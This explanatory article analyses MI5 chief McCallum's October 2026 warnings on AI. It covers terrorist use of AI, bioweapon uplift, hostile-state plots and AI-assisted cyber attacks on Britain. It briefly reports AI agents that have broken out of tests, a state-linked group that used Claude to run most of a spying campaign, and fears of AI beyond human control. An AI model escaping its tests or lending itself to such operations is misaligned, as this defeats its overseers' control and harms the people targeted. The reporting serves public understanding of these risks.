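# MI5's October 2026 warning on AI, terrorism and biological weapons

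## What did the head of MI5 say about AI in October 2026?

MI5, formally the Security Service, is Britain's domestic security and counter-intelligence agency. It investigates terrorism inside the United Kingdom, as well as spying, sabotage and other hostile acts by foreign governments. On 13 October 2026 its director general, Sir Ken McCallum, discussed artificial intelligence in a public speech on threats to the country. He said AI was already intensifying the contest between cyber attackers and defenders, and that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use it. He was most worried about its misuse in biological weapons, which he said had not yet happened. He also said AI itself could be a danger, and announced a new AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC) inside MI5 to write the government's assessments of threats involving AI.

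MI5's two sister services are MI6, which collects intelligence abroad, and GCHQ, which intercepts and analyses communications. GCHQ includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which defends Britain against cyber attack. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body outside the intelligence agencies, tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and studies the safeguards that might contain them.

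McCallum has worked for MI5 for 30 years and has led it since 2020. His speech was one of MI5's "annual threat updates". In the 2022 update, transcribed in MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update*, he described it as a public account of the threats to the UK and of what MI5 and its partners do about them. The updates aren't always annual, as the 2024 update was the first since 2022, according to The Week's *What are the main security threats facing the UK?*. The director general speaks to an invited audience at Thames House, MI5's London headquarters, and in 2026 he also took questions from reporters.

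AI was one of several subjects McCallum covered that day. His main theme was a "new era" of national security, in which hostile states (he named Russia, Iran and China) occupy MI5 about as much as terrorism does, according to remarks quoted in CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). In response, he called for three kinds of resilience, which Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026): systemic resilience, which covers such things as critical infrastructure; societal resilience against attempts to divide people; and technological resilience, which includes AI.

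### The claims, from the firmest to the most tentative

McCallum's claims about AI ranged roughly from things MI5 has already seen to things nobody has seen. He was firmest about cyber security. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) quoted him as saying that AI was "supercharging the cybersecurity contest between attackers and defenders". Constantin reported in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (2026) that it was "already" doing so, which makes this a claim about the present. Defenders can use AI to find and repair weak points, just as attackers can use it to find and exploit them, so a faster contest may favour either side or neither, and McCallum's description does not imply that the attackers are winning.

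Reports differ on what McCallum said about propaganda. According to Constantin's report, he said AI can produce propaganda tailored to each person, while Reuters' summary has him saying that AI is already producing it. Neither put this part in quotation marks, so it seems safer to credit him with the weaker version, that AI can do this. Pandith would probably go further. She argued in the Council on Foreign Relations piece that AI has such low barriers to entry that any militant group with internet access can make highly personalised content. Neither report has McCallum making a claim about whether personalised propaganda persuades more people than the ordinary kind.

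"We've caught terrorists seeking to exploit AI", he said, to improve their reconnaissance (scouting a target before an attack) and their methods of attack. He was describing attempts that MI5 had found in its own investigations. In that sentence he did not say whether AI had made any plot more dangerous, and he gave no dates or number of cases. The remark doesn't show how common such attempts are, because MI5 can report only the ones it detects.

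McCallum ended the same sentence "with AI-enabled drones adding a new twist", as Adler quoted it in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* (2026). An AI-enabled drone carries software that does some of a human pilot's work, such as navigating or recognising objects. The phrase could mean that MI5 has caught terrorists who meant to use such drones, or that McCallum was mentioning a further difficulty that his officers expect. The summary at the top of Khanna's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) includes drones among the things that terrorists are already attempting. Reuters wrote only that the drones added a new challenge, which assumes less, and McCallum's words do not require the stronger reading.

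He said the misuse of AI that worried him most was its potential to "change the stakes" on existing or even new bioweapons. Unlike his earlier points, this was about what might happen, and he did not claim any actual cases. He may have been ranking dangers by how bad the outcome would be, as people who plan for rare catastrophes usually do. If so, his ranking is not evidence of how likely the outcome is.

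Reporters paraphrased the "not yet" slightly differently. CNN wrote that the technology had the potential to help make destructive bioweapons and that nobody had yet realised this potential. Constantin wrote that the misuse had not happened. Constantin's wording is plainly about what people have done with AI, but a reader could take CNN's to be about what AI can do. The difference matters because a model might be able to give real help with a biological weapon for some time before anyone tried to get it. Reuters also specified that the head of MI5 had in mind terrorists developing bioweapons or even creating new pathogens. The other two reports don't say who would make the weapons, and states have built biological weapons before.

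"Change the stakes" is also vague. It could mean that more people become able to make a weapon, or that people who are already able make a worse one. McCallum was somewhat clearer when he told the press, in an answer that CNN quoted, that if governments failed to put effective "guardrails" around the technology, "comparatively low sophistication actors may have a capability uplift". In AI safety testing, "uplift" means how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other means available, such as a search engine. McCallum was therefore worried that AI could let people with little skill do what once took a lot of it.

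He hedged the answer twice, with "may" and with the condition about guardrails. The condition makes it a claim about policy as much as technology, because it implies that if governments act well, the uplift might not arrive, or might not reach the people he fears. As CNN reported it, the remark covers capabilities in general, so it would also apply to an unskilled person who gets help with a cyber attack.

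His remarks on AI as a danger in itself were the most tentative. He said that human history has given people "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are", without making a prediction or giving a date.

McCallum cited his own record as a reason to take the warnings seriously. In a passage that Khanna quoted, he said that over 30 years he had received reports of untold thousands of threats and learned to judge them soberly: "I'm not easy to alarm, and neither is my organisation". His record counts for a lot when he describes MI5's cases, because he has spent his career assessing reports of plots. It counts for less on biological misuse, where he has no cases to learn from, and hardly at all on an actor cleverer than human beings, because by his own account nobody has the relevant experience.

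Pandith thought McCallum gave too little time to the algorithms that choose which posts and videos social media users see next. He referred in passing to "polarizing algorithms" and to what they feed teenagers in their bedrooms. In Pandith's view, these algorithms do much to create echo chambers in which young people take up extremism. This was an expert's opinion, and she offered no measurement of the effect. But where McCallum discussed terrorism and AI together, he did talk mostly about what terrorists do with AI tools, and much less about how the platforms' own systems affect people who may become terrorists.

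### Where the headlines put "supercharging"

McCallum used the verb "supercharge" about cyber security. CNN wrote in its headline that AI "supercharges rising threats", without limiting the claim to cyber. Its report opened with the equally broad but more cautious claim that AI "could" supercharge a wide array of threats from states and terrorists. Several paragraphs later, in a passage fewer readers will have reached, CNN came closest to the speech by writing that AI was "already supercharging" some of these threats, especially in cyber security.

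In his sentence about terrorists, McCallum described attempts by people MI5 had caught. That does not show that AI already makes terrorism in Britain much worse, though someone who read only the headline might well conclude that it does.

Khanna used the word much as McCallum had, writing that AI was "supercharging" the country's cybersecurity challenges, but the summary above the article extended it to national security risks as well. Khanna's word "challenges" also omits the defenders' side of the contest. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) quoted the other memorable phrase and kept the original hedge, "could".

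Other news outlets did not make AI their main story. Associated Press' *MI5 chief says Iran is targeting military sites* (2026) led with a suspected plot at a British air base. Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief* had AI only in its subheading, which was about extremist groups that might use it to develop bioweapons. People who remember the October update as a speech about AI probably saw only some of the coverage.

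### What had changed since October 2025

McCallum had already talked about AI in the previous update, on 16 October 2025. MI5's introduction to that speech, which the Hull & Humber Chamber reposted as *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025), focused more on near-record volumes of terrorism investigations and fast-rising state threats than on AI. Insurance Journal (2025) reported McCallum as saying that British security services used AI to make their work more effective, while terrorists used it for propaganda and for scouting targets, and states used it to manipulate elections and improve cyber attacks. Paton Walsh, who covered the speech for CNN, reported that terrorists were also trying to use AI for weapons research.

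In 2025, McCallum drew attention by saying that AI systems acting without human control could one day pose a security threat. He said British spies had begun work on the risk, according to The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025). He said it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, but he also warned against hype and scaremongering and said he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios". LBC carried the same story under the same headline.

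The table sets the reported claims of the two speeches side by side.

| Subject | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | States use AI to sharpen their attacks | AI is "already supercharging" the contest between attackers and defenders |
| Propaganda | Terrorists use AI to make it | AI can tailor it to each person |
| Planning attacks | Terrorists use AI to scout targets | MI5 has caught terrorists trying to improve their scouting and attack methods with AI |
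| Weapons | Terrorists try to use AI in weapons research | AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons, but this has not happened |
| AI as a danger in itself | AI outside human control could one day threaten security | People have no experience of an actor smarter than they are |
| MI5's response | Early work on the risk from AI outside human control | A new centre to assess threats involving AI |

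The largest addition since 2025 is biology. In 2025 "weapons research" was one item in a list of things that terrorists wanted from AI, with no kind of weapon singled out. A year later, biological weapons were the misuse that concerned McCallum most. He said in the same speech that this misuse had not happened, so the change does not show that MI5 had uncovered a biological plot that used AI. MI5 may have changed its view of what AI could make possible, or McCallum may have decided to state in public a worry that the service already had.

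The head of MI5 had already said in 2025 that terrorists were using AI, or at least trying to, for reconnaissance, though much of the 2026 coverage implied the claim was more recent. The 2026 version adds the word "caught", which ties the claim to actual investigations, and it mentions methods of attack as well as the scouting of targets. It does not claim that AI had a greater effect. If anything, "seeking to exploit" is more cautious than Insurance Journal's account of the 2025 speech, which said terrorists employed AI, though Paton Walsh's account of that speech also said they were only trying to harness it. These statements don't show how much the practice grew in the year between the speeches.

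The 2025 remark on cyber security was about attacks by hostile states, while the 2026 remark covers attackers of every kind, as well as defenders.

His tone about AI itself shifted more. In 2025 he hedged the idea of uncontrollable AI with a reference to Hollywood. In 2026 he spoke of an actor capable of "out-thinking us" and announced a new institution. He still showed some wariness about hype by asking the institution to "separate the bluster from the realities".

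Other agency heads gave similar warnings. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, spoke in April 2026 of "tumultuous uncertainty" caused by fast-moving AI and geopolitical tensions. On 27 May Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, told an audience at Bletchley Park that the UK and its allies had a narrowing window to stay ahead on technology. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Chief Urges Action as AI Reshapes Cyber Threats* reported both warnings. In early December Blaise Metreweli, the chief of MI6, told the world to prepare for "broad, complex cyber disruption ahead" and called for a global agreement on AI, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* (2026). Associated Press' *British Spy Chief Warns of AI’s ‘Catastrophic Risks’ and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026) reported that she also spoke of "potentially catastrophic risks" and urged developers to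 open their laboratories to testing and keep humans involved in all key decisions.

All of these warnings mention cyber attack, the subject on which McCallum was firmest. The four officials' agreement deserves some weight, but less than four independent findings would, because the officials serve one government and their agencies share intelligence.

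## How serious is the threat from hostile states, and what part does AI play?

McCallum used "more contested era" to mean that powerful states are again working against one another inside countries such as Britain, mostly by means short of open war. CNN reported that he contrasted it with the stability of the years after the Cold War. He had put the point more bluntly in a 2024 interview, saying there had been a "20- to 30-year holiday" from serious conflict between sophisticated states, and "It's back, I'm afraid". The interview appeared in the British press, and MCAC, a state intelligence centre in Maryland, reposted it as *MI5 forced to 'pare back' counter-terrorism work due to rogue states* (2024).

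The earlier respite was only from state threats. In an October 2024 speech reported in the BBC's *Russia on mission to cause mayhem on UK streets, warns MI5*, McCallum described the first 20 years of his career as "crammed full of terrorist threats". He said that MI5 now faces those threats alongside assassination and sabotage plots backed by foreign governments, during a major land war in Europe.

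McCallum denied that this was a "temporary blip". Two current conflicts explain a lot of the activity, and some of the plots might end if both conflicts did. Russia is fighting Ukraine, which Britain supports, and American bombers have flown from a British base to strike Iran. McCallum's best evidence is that MI5's state-threat caseload has grown over a decade that includes several years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But he gave only the total growth, so most of it could have come after the invasion. His denial is a reasonable forecast, but the published figures can't prove it.

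### What the figures count

McCallum's figures measure different things. The 2026 figures below come from CNN's account of the speech, the 2025 figures from a Reuters story carried by the American radio station WKZO (2025), and the 2024 figure from the BBC.

| Figure | Year of speech | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| State-threat caseload has quadrupled in a decade | 2026 | MI5's own cases, as a ratio without the numbers behind it |
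| More resource than in the Cold War | 2026 | The amount MI5 devotes to countering state threats, which may be a smaller share of a larger total |
| State and terrorist work "pretty much of equal scale" | 2026 | The size of MI5's two operational missions |
| More than 50 arrests | 2026 | People arrested in Britain over Iran-linked plots, whether or not prosecutors charged them |
| 35% rise | 2025 | People under investigation over state-threat activity |
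| More than 20 plots | 2025 | Potentially lethal plots, backed by Iran, that MI5 tracked |
| 48% rise | 2024 | State-threat investigations, over one year |

A fourfold rise over ten years is about 15% a year. The increases McCallum reported in 2024 and 2025 were two or three times that, so growth has probably sped up. The comparison is rough because the 2025 figure counts people, and one case can have many suspects. Paton Walsh (2025), in *'A new era'*, described the figure as the number of suspects investigated each year for possibly working for a hostile government.

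The two Iranian figures are also hard to compare. Police can make several arrests over one plot, so the 50 arrests might come from fewer than the 20 plots that McCallum reported the year before. He said that Iran had expanded its campaign over the past year, but the arrests alone don't show that.

The two missions may have become equal in size partly because MI5 took on fewer terrorist cases than it otherwise would have. In the 2024 interview, McCallum said MI5's resources were "finite" and that it had made "uncomfortable choices" about where to pare back its counter-terrorism work. In 2026 he still called terrorism a top concern and said an attack was "highly likely".

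These numbers all measure what MI5 does, which is only an indirect guide to what hostile states do. MI5's caseload can grow because there are more plots, but also because it has hired more investigators or Parliament has created new offences, as it did in the National Security Act 2023. Hiring and new offences seem unlikely to account for most of a fourfold rise, but nobody outside government can check. Court cases are a better test of the threat, because prosecutors have to show their evidence to an independent court.

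### Russia and its hired hands

McCallum called Russia "aggressor number one". According to Reuters, he said it was escalating "hybrid" warfare, meaning hostile acts kept below the level that would bring a direct NATO response. His examples from elsewhere in Europe were a cyber attack on Polish energy infrastructure and an attempt to destroy a cargo plane in Germany with a drone carrying explosives.

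His British example was an alleged plan to sabotage a drone factory in Swindon, in the west of England. Prosecutors charged Joshua Cammidge, a 31-year-old British man, in September 2026. *British man charged with aiding Russian spies to sabotage UK drone factory* (Melley, 2026) reports that they told a London court he had been in contact with a suspected representative of the GRU Volunteer Corps, a group that Russia's military intelligence agency controls. The Jerusalem Post's *UK man accused of Russian-linked plot against drone factories* adds that he is accused of giving Russian intelligence details of four drone factories and volunteering to sabotage them.

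Cammidge is charged with assisting a foreign intelligence service, so prosecutors do not have to show that he damaged anything. He entered no plea at his first appearance, and the magistrates kept him in custody until a hearing at the Central Criminal Court on 25 September. He had not been convicted when McCallum spoke, and McCallum was careful to say "allegedly". Russia denies involvement in hostile acts in Britain and other Western countries.

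McCallum said Russia now depends on volunteers and criminals because it has lost so many of its own people. Since the invasion of Ukraine, host countries have expelled more than 1,000 Russian officials from embassies. European countries alone had expelled more than 750 by October 2024, when he said "a great majority" of them had been spies, according to Khaleej Times' *MI5 spy chief details security threats facing UK* (2024).

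An embassy job gives an intelligence officer a reason to live in the country and, if the officer is an accredited diplomat, protection from prosecution. The officer can meet possible recruits, decide which are reliable and supervise them in person. Once the officer goes home, someone else has to do this work.

A hostile state can use criminals as proxies. Its intelligence service, often through a go-between, offers a local person money for a job such as following a journalist or setting fire to a building. The recruit needs no spy training or sympathy for the cause, and may not know who is paying. If police catch the recruit, the state can deny knowing about the job. The work is worse, however, because people who commit crimes for cash may be careless or may talk, and some are already known to the police.

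British courts have convicted people in cases like this. Reuters' *UK facing growing threat from Russia, Iran, and terrorists, MI5 chief says* (2025) mentions six Bulgarians jailed for spying for Russia, and five men convicted over an arson attack in London that officials said Wagner, a Russian mercenary group, had ordered. These cases are stronger evidence for the use of proxies than the Swindon charge, which a jury has not yet decided.

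McCallum took the hiring of criminals as a sign of weakness, saying these were not "the actions of a great power with the strategic upper hand". He is probably right about spying, which needs patience and access, but less so about sabotage, because an amateur can start a fire. Many small, clumsy plots would also raise MI5's caseload even if each were less dangerous than a trained officer's work, which may explain why the caseload kept growing while Russia's capabilities shrank.

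The expulsions can't fully explain the use of criminals, since Iran uses them too. Proxies are cheap and deniable, so a government might well prefer them even with a fully staffed embassy.

### Iran and the airbase

McCallum said Iran uses criminal proxies against its opponents, Iranian media organisations and Israeli interests in Britain. Reporting on the speech, CNN wrote that most of the plots linked to the 50 or so arrests were directed against British Jewish communities, while Reuters wrote that many were.

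McCallum also saw a change in what Iran was aiming at. He spoke of "Iranian ambitions to come at harder targets, like military sites", an allusion to RAF Fairford, an airbase in south-west England that US bombers have used. Police began investigating a suspected plot against the base in September 2026. They arrested seven men on suspicion of preparing terrorist acts and had released all of them on bail by 8 October, according to Reuters' *Latest suspect in RAF Fairford airbase plot released on bail* (2026). The United States withdrew its bombers, citing a threat linked to Iran.

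Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful branch of its armed forces, had "almost certainly" directed the plot. Several senior Iranian officials strongly denied it. McCallum refused to give details while the investigation was open, but he called the incident "not unique" and said there had been others in Britain and around the world.

Since his speech, prosecutors have charged two British men in the case, both 24. One is charged with assisting a foreign intelligence service, believed to be in Iran, and the other with entering a prohibited place for a purpose "prejudicial" to the UK, according to Al-Monitor's *Two charged with UK security offences over airbase plot* (2026). By 20 November, the two men, Mohmed Abdulkarim and Nouman Essghir, were due to stand trial, according to *Two men to stand trial for alleged Iran-linked plot at RAF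 Fairford* (Tahir, 2026).

Police made the arrests under terrorism law, but both charges are under the National Security Act. As Al-Monitor described them, neither is for preparing an attack. This doesn't show there was no plan for violence, because prosecutors often charge what they can most easily prove. A guilty verdict on these charges also would not by itself confirm what the prime minister said about who directed the plot.

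### China

McCallum's complaint against China was about espionage. He cited an alert that MI5 sent to universities and researchers two weeks before the speech, and a case earlier in 2026 that produced the "first ever convictions for national security offences" connected to Beijing. CNN's one-line account of the case does not include the defendants' names, offences or sentences.

This is the only one of the three cases McCallum cited to have ended in convictions, which makes it the firmest legally, although the public accusations against Russia and Iran were more dramatic. "First ever" refers to the record of prosecutions, so it is little guide to when Chinese spying in Britain began. Prosecutors have found these cases hard to bring. A year earlier, officials were blaming each other for the collapse of another China spy case, as Associated Press' *MI5 chief says China is a security threat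 to UK* (2025) reported. China, like Russia and Iran, has denied Britain's accusations of hostile activity, according to WKZO.

### What AI adds

The charges reported in the Swindon and Fairford cases do not involve AI, and McCallum did not link AI to either case in the remarks that CNN and Reuters reported. A trial could still reveal that a defendant used a chatbot to look something up. So far, the plots are evidence that hostile states are active in Britain, but not that AI has made those states more dangerous.

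The evidence on propaganda is better, though less of it comes from McCallum than one might expect. In 2025 he linked AI to election meddling by states, but Reuters' summary of his 2026 speech does not tie his remark on tailored propaganda to any government. The Council on Foreign Relations quoted his warning that those who mean Britain harm are trying "to divide our communities and turn us against one another", but such efforts long predate AI.

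The most detailed public cases come from AI companies, which can see what their customers type. In May 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations, including ones from Russia, China and Iran. The operators had used its models to write comments and articles in several languages and to invent names and biographies for fake accounts. OpenAI found no sign that using its models had meaningfully increased the operations' audiences.

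MI5 took a similar view of Russian efforts a year ago. In the October 2025 speech, which the Hull & Humber Chamber reposted, McCallum described attempts by figures based in Russia to sow division online as "largely unsuccessful". Models have become much more capable since both judgements were made. A company can also monitor only its own service. If a government runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers, the model's maker has no record of it. The published cases show that states use AI for influence, though not that it works, and they probably understate how much states use it.

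In the early public record, spies used AI for fairly routine office work. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft said they had closed accounts used by five hacking groups with links to the governments of Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. The groups had mostly used the models to research public information, translate documents and help with simple programming. Junior analysts do this kind of work, and an intelligence service that can do it faster can cover more targets, even if no single operation becomes more sophisticated.

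AI could matter more if it made proxies better at their work. Hired criminals usually lack skill and guidance, and an intelligence service that has lost its officers abroad has few people to provide either. A model that can translate, plan and answer questions might provide some of both. McCallum's worry about AI making unskilled people more capable would fit these recruits well, though in CNN's report he did not apply it to them. This is speculation, and none of the cases he cited shows a state using AI to recruit or direct a proxy. Recruits would also still have to turn up in person, which is when many of them get caught.

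State threats and McCallum's claims about AI overlap most clearly in cyber attacks. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 cyber incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations that support it in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% were linked to states. That figure does not show how many of the attackers used AI.

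## Is AI already changing cyber attacks on Britain?

AI is very probably already changing cyber attacks on Britain, though the public evidence shows more about how attackers use it than about how much extra harm it does. On 24 November 2026, six weeks after McCallum's speech, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyber attacks assisted by AI. Two days later the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays Britain's pensions and benefits, detected an attack that the prime minister later blamed partly on AI. The government has also used AI to find more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in its own systems. This fits McCallum's claim that AI is speeding up both attackers and defenders.

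### Where AI saves time

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has set it up, that an intruder can use. Attackers often don't need to discover new ones, because many organisations leave old ones unrepaired for years. But they need to find out which organisations still have which flaws. That is slow, boring work for a person, and AI can do much of it quickly and cheaply. AI can also write convincing messages in good English, so bad grammar no longer gives away a foreign fraudster. With AI, one person can run many attempts at once, which makes it worth attacking organisations that were too small to justify a skilled hacker's time.

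Defenders can use the same abilities, and they have lawful access to their own systems, and their staff know how those systems work. In June 2026 Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said the government was using AI to find flaws that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*).

A defender who finds a flaw still has to check that it is real, write a repair, make sure the repair doesn't break anything else, and install it on every affected machine. An attacker can skip all of that and needs only one flaw that can still be exploited. So even if AI speeds up the search for flaws equally for both sides, it could leave defenders worse off for a while.

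### The rise that the NCSC reported

The November warning concerned "agentic" tools, in which an AI model carries out a series of steps with little supervision. Developers wrote these tools for authorised security testing, but attackers have adopted them. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

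The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the AI was using tools already available to a typical attacker, but it also described "an uplift in capability". Both can be true because the uplift is mostly in labour. The agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. In its annual review in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expected AI to change the speed and scale of attacks more than the attackers' goals.

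The NCSC believes standard precautions would prevent nearly every attack it has seen, which is fairly good news for organisations that keep their systems up to date. But many organisations neglected those precautions when attacks were slower, and they now have less time to catch up.

Some of the rise may come from better detection. The NCSC said the tools are "noisy", meaning they cause a lot of activity that defenders can spot. Once investigators learn to recognise a tool, they will find it in incidents they would previously have recorded as ordinary hacking. The count will miss quieter uses of AI, such as help writing a fraudulent email, which may leave no trace.

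On 3 November, three weeks before the warning, officials launching the NCSC's annual review pointed to a surge in the number of flaws that software makers were finding and fixing. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than 1,000 repairs in a month. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers' use of such flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

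Both statements could be true. Attackers may have switched to AI without carrying out many more attacks in total. Also, the review covers the year to 31 August, so it ends just before the reported rise begins.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate a real rise from better detection.

| Evidence | If attacks really rose | If only detection improved |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents of every kind, with or without AI | More of them | About the same number |
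| Time between the announcement of a flaw and its first use in an attack | Shorter | Unchanged |
| Attacks on decoy computers that researchers keep the same from year to year | More of them | About the same number |
| Older incidents, re-examined with today's methods | Few signs of AI before September | Many signs that investigators had missed |

Without this sort of evidence, nobody outside government can tell how large the "marked" rise is. At least some of it is probably real, because capable models and ready-made tools were becoming cheaper and easier to get over the same period.

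### What the NCSC expects by 2028

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, gave the 75% figure for state-linked incidents in a lecture at RUSI, a defence think tank. The figure leaves out attacks on most businesses and the public, where criminals may well do more of the damage. According to RUSI, he also forecast in the lecture that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale" across critical national infrastructure.

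In British intelligence assessments, "likely" means a chance of roughly 55% to 75%. The headline of the NCSC's November press release, *Cyber chief*, left out both "likely" and "at scale" from Horne's forecast and described the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". Without "at scale", a single AI-assisted attack on a water company would make the headline true but would not fulfil the forecast. The NCSC's written assessment of the period to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, draws partly on classified intelligence, so outsiders can't examine all the grounds for it.

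In a 2025 assessment, the NCSC expected the most important change to come from AI-assisted research into vulnerabilities. The large number of flaws found in 2026 suggests that it was right.

Tests of AI models also support the forecast. AISI measures the length of the cyber security tasks that models can complete reliably, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth each year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Two newer models then exceeded both trends, though AISI was unsure whether this marked a new, faster trend.

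On 1 December the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* announced a further jump in AI's hacking ability. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, a practice network with no deliberately planted flaw. AISI calls such tests "an imperfect measure of AI's real-world impact", and a practice network has no staff watching for intruders.

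The companies that make the strongest models can try to stop attackers from using them, but they can't control who uses open-weight models. AISI found that the best open-weight model it tested, released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for models released during most of 2025. If the gap stays at four to seven months, anyone could download a model with abilities like those in the December result by about the middle of 2027.

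### A spying campaign run largely by AI

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported one of the clearest cases in November 2025. It said it had detected a spying campaign two months earlier and attributed it, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude against about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broken into a small number of them.

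Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. People still chose the targets. Claude made mistakes that the operators would have had to catch, such as reporting login details that didn't work and presenting public information as secret. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone else to check its account.

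The case shows that more than a year ago a state-backed group trusted AI with most of an operation, but it is not evidence of an attack on Britain, because Anthropic didn't name the targets. Anthropic could see what the attackers typed and what Claude did in response. An attacked organisation usually sees only what happens on its own systems, and has to work out from this whether AI was involved.

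### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The DWP, which spends more than any other government department, detected an intrusion on the night of Thursday 26 November 2026. By the next morning, DWP (2026) had announced that it was taking some online services down as a precaution, but that pensions and benefits would still arrive as normal.

The closures affected the state pension, Personal Independence Payment (a disability benefit) and Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. They left 8.4 million Universal Credit claimants unable to reach their online accounts, according to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026), which cited The Independent. The DWP itself switched the services off, so the size of the disruption isn't a measure of how far the attackers got.

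On Saturday the department confirmed that this was a deliberate attack, calling it "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems". Some of the affected systems held personal data. Pylas (2026), in *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*, reported for the Associated Press that the department had found no evidence that anyone had compromised personal details, and that the prime minister's office had seen no sign of attacks on other departments.

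The DWP put 600 extra staff on its telephone lines from Monday 30 November. Universal Credit accounts returned on 2 December, while the pension and disability services stayed offline, according to the timeline in Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*. Peters (2026) reported in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* that the department had warned access might come and go at first. On 3 December a minister told MPs in a written answer that the department was still restoring services and had not estimated the cost (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

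Burnham linked the attack to AI on 30 November, when he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He first said that the speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" that the attackers had used AI, then went further in the same answer, saying "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". His office said that day only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI. Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, told the Commons that his department believed AI tools had enabled the attack. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) sets out the different statements.

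Burnham's word "confirming" is too strong for the reason he gave. Speed is a fair sign of automation, but hackers used fast automated tools long before they had AI models. The nature of the activity might be better evidence if, for example, it matched one of the agentic tools the NCSC had described days earlier, but the government hasn't said that it did. Downing Street's word "suggested" fits the published evidence better, though Burnham may have seen classified evidence that justifies "confirming".

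Burnham also had a political use for the claim. *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told MPs at the same hearing, "We're at the tipping point", and said he would seek a global agreement on AI. That is a reason to wait for the investigators' findings, though it doesn't make the claim wrong.

By 3 December the government had not named a suspect, described the method or said which agency had concluded that AI was involved. Nor had it said whether AI helped human hackers or carried out most of the attack itself. McFadden called the attack deliberate and malicious, which would rule out an accident with one of the AI agents that have broken out of tests. On 2 December Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that nobody yet knew whether a state was responsible. Canada made a similar claim about an attack on its own networks on the same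 day that Burnham made his, and KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* pointed out that neither government has shown its evidence.

Burnham has ordered an urgent investigation into the cause and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. Until the investigation reports, the attack is weak evidence for McCallum's claim. The NCSC's warning two days earlier is better evidence because it drew on incidents at many organisations.

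### The government's own search for flaws

There is some numerical evidence for the part of McCallum's claim about defenders. On 12 October, the day before his speech, the government said that two pilot schemes using AI had identified and dealt with more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in its systems. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) gives this figure in its opening summary, but further down calls the vulnerabilities "potential". The difference matters because AI tools often report flaws that turn out to be harmless.

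One of the pilots searched computer code that nine government organisations had made public. In a month it produced 407 findings, according to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Some could have exposed data or let an outsider take over part of a service. Others were already known or had been made harmless by other protections. Staff repaired all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

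The AI cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 a finding, excluding the wages of the specialists who checked the results. The models produced possible flaws far faster than the specialists could check them. The centre said "Finding isn't the same as fixing". An attacker could search the same public code for a similar price and wouldn't have to repair anything.

Repair is especially slow in government because many departments depend on very old systems. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, has blamed high costs, skills shortages and split responsibilities for the slow replacement of these systems. POST, which briefs Parliament on science, says AI can't modernise old software by itself. In January 2026 the government admitted that it could not meet its 2030 target for protecting all its organisations against known vulnerabilities, the kind that the NCSC says AI-assisted attackers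 are now using.

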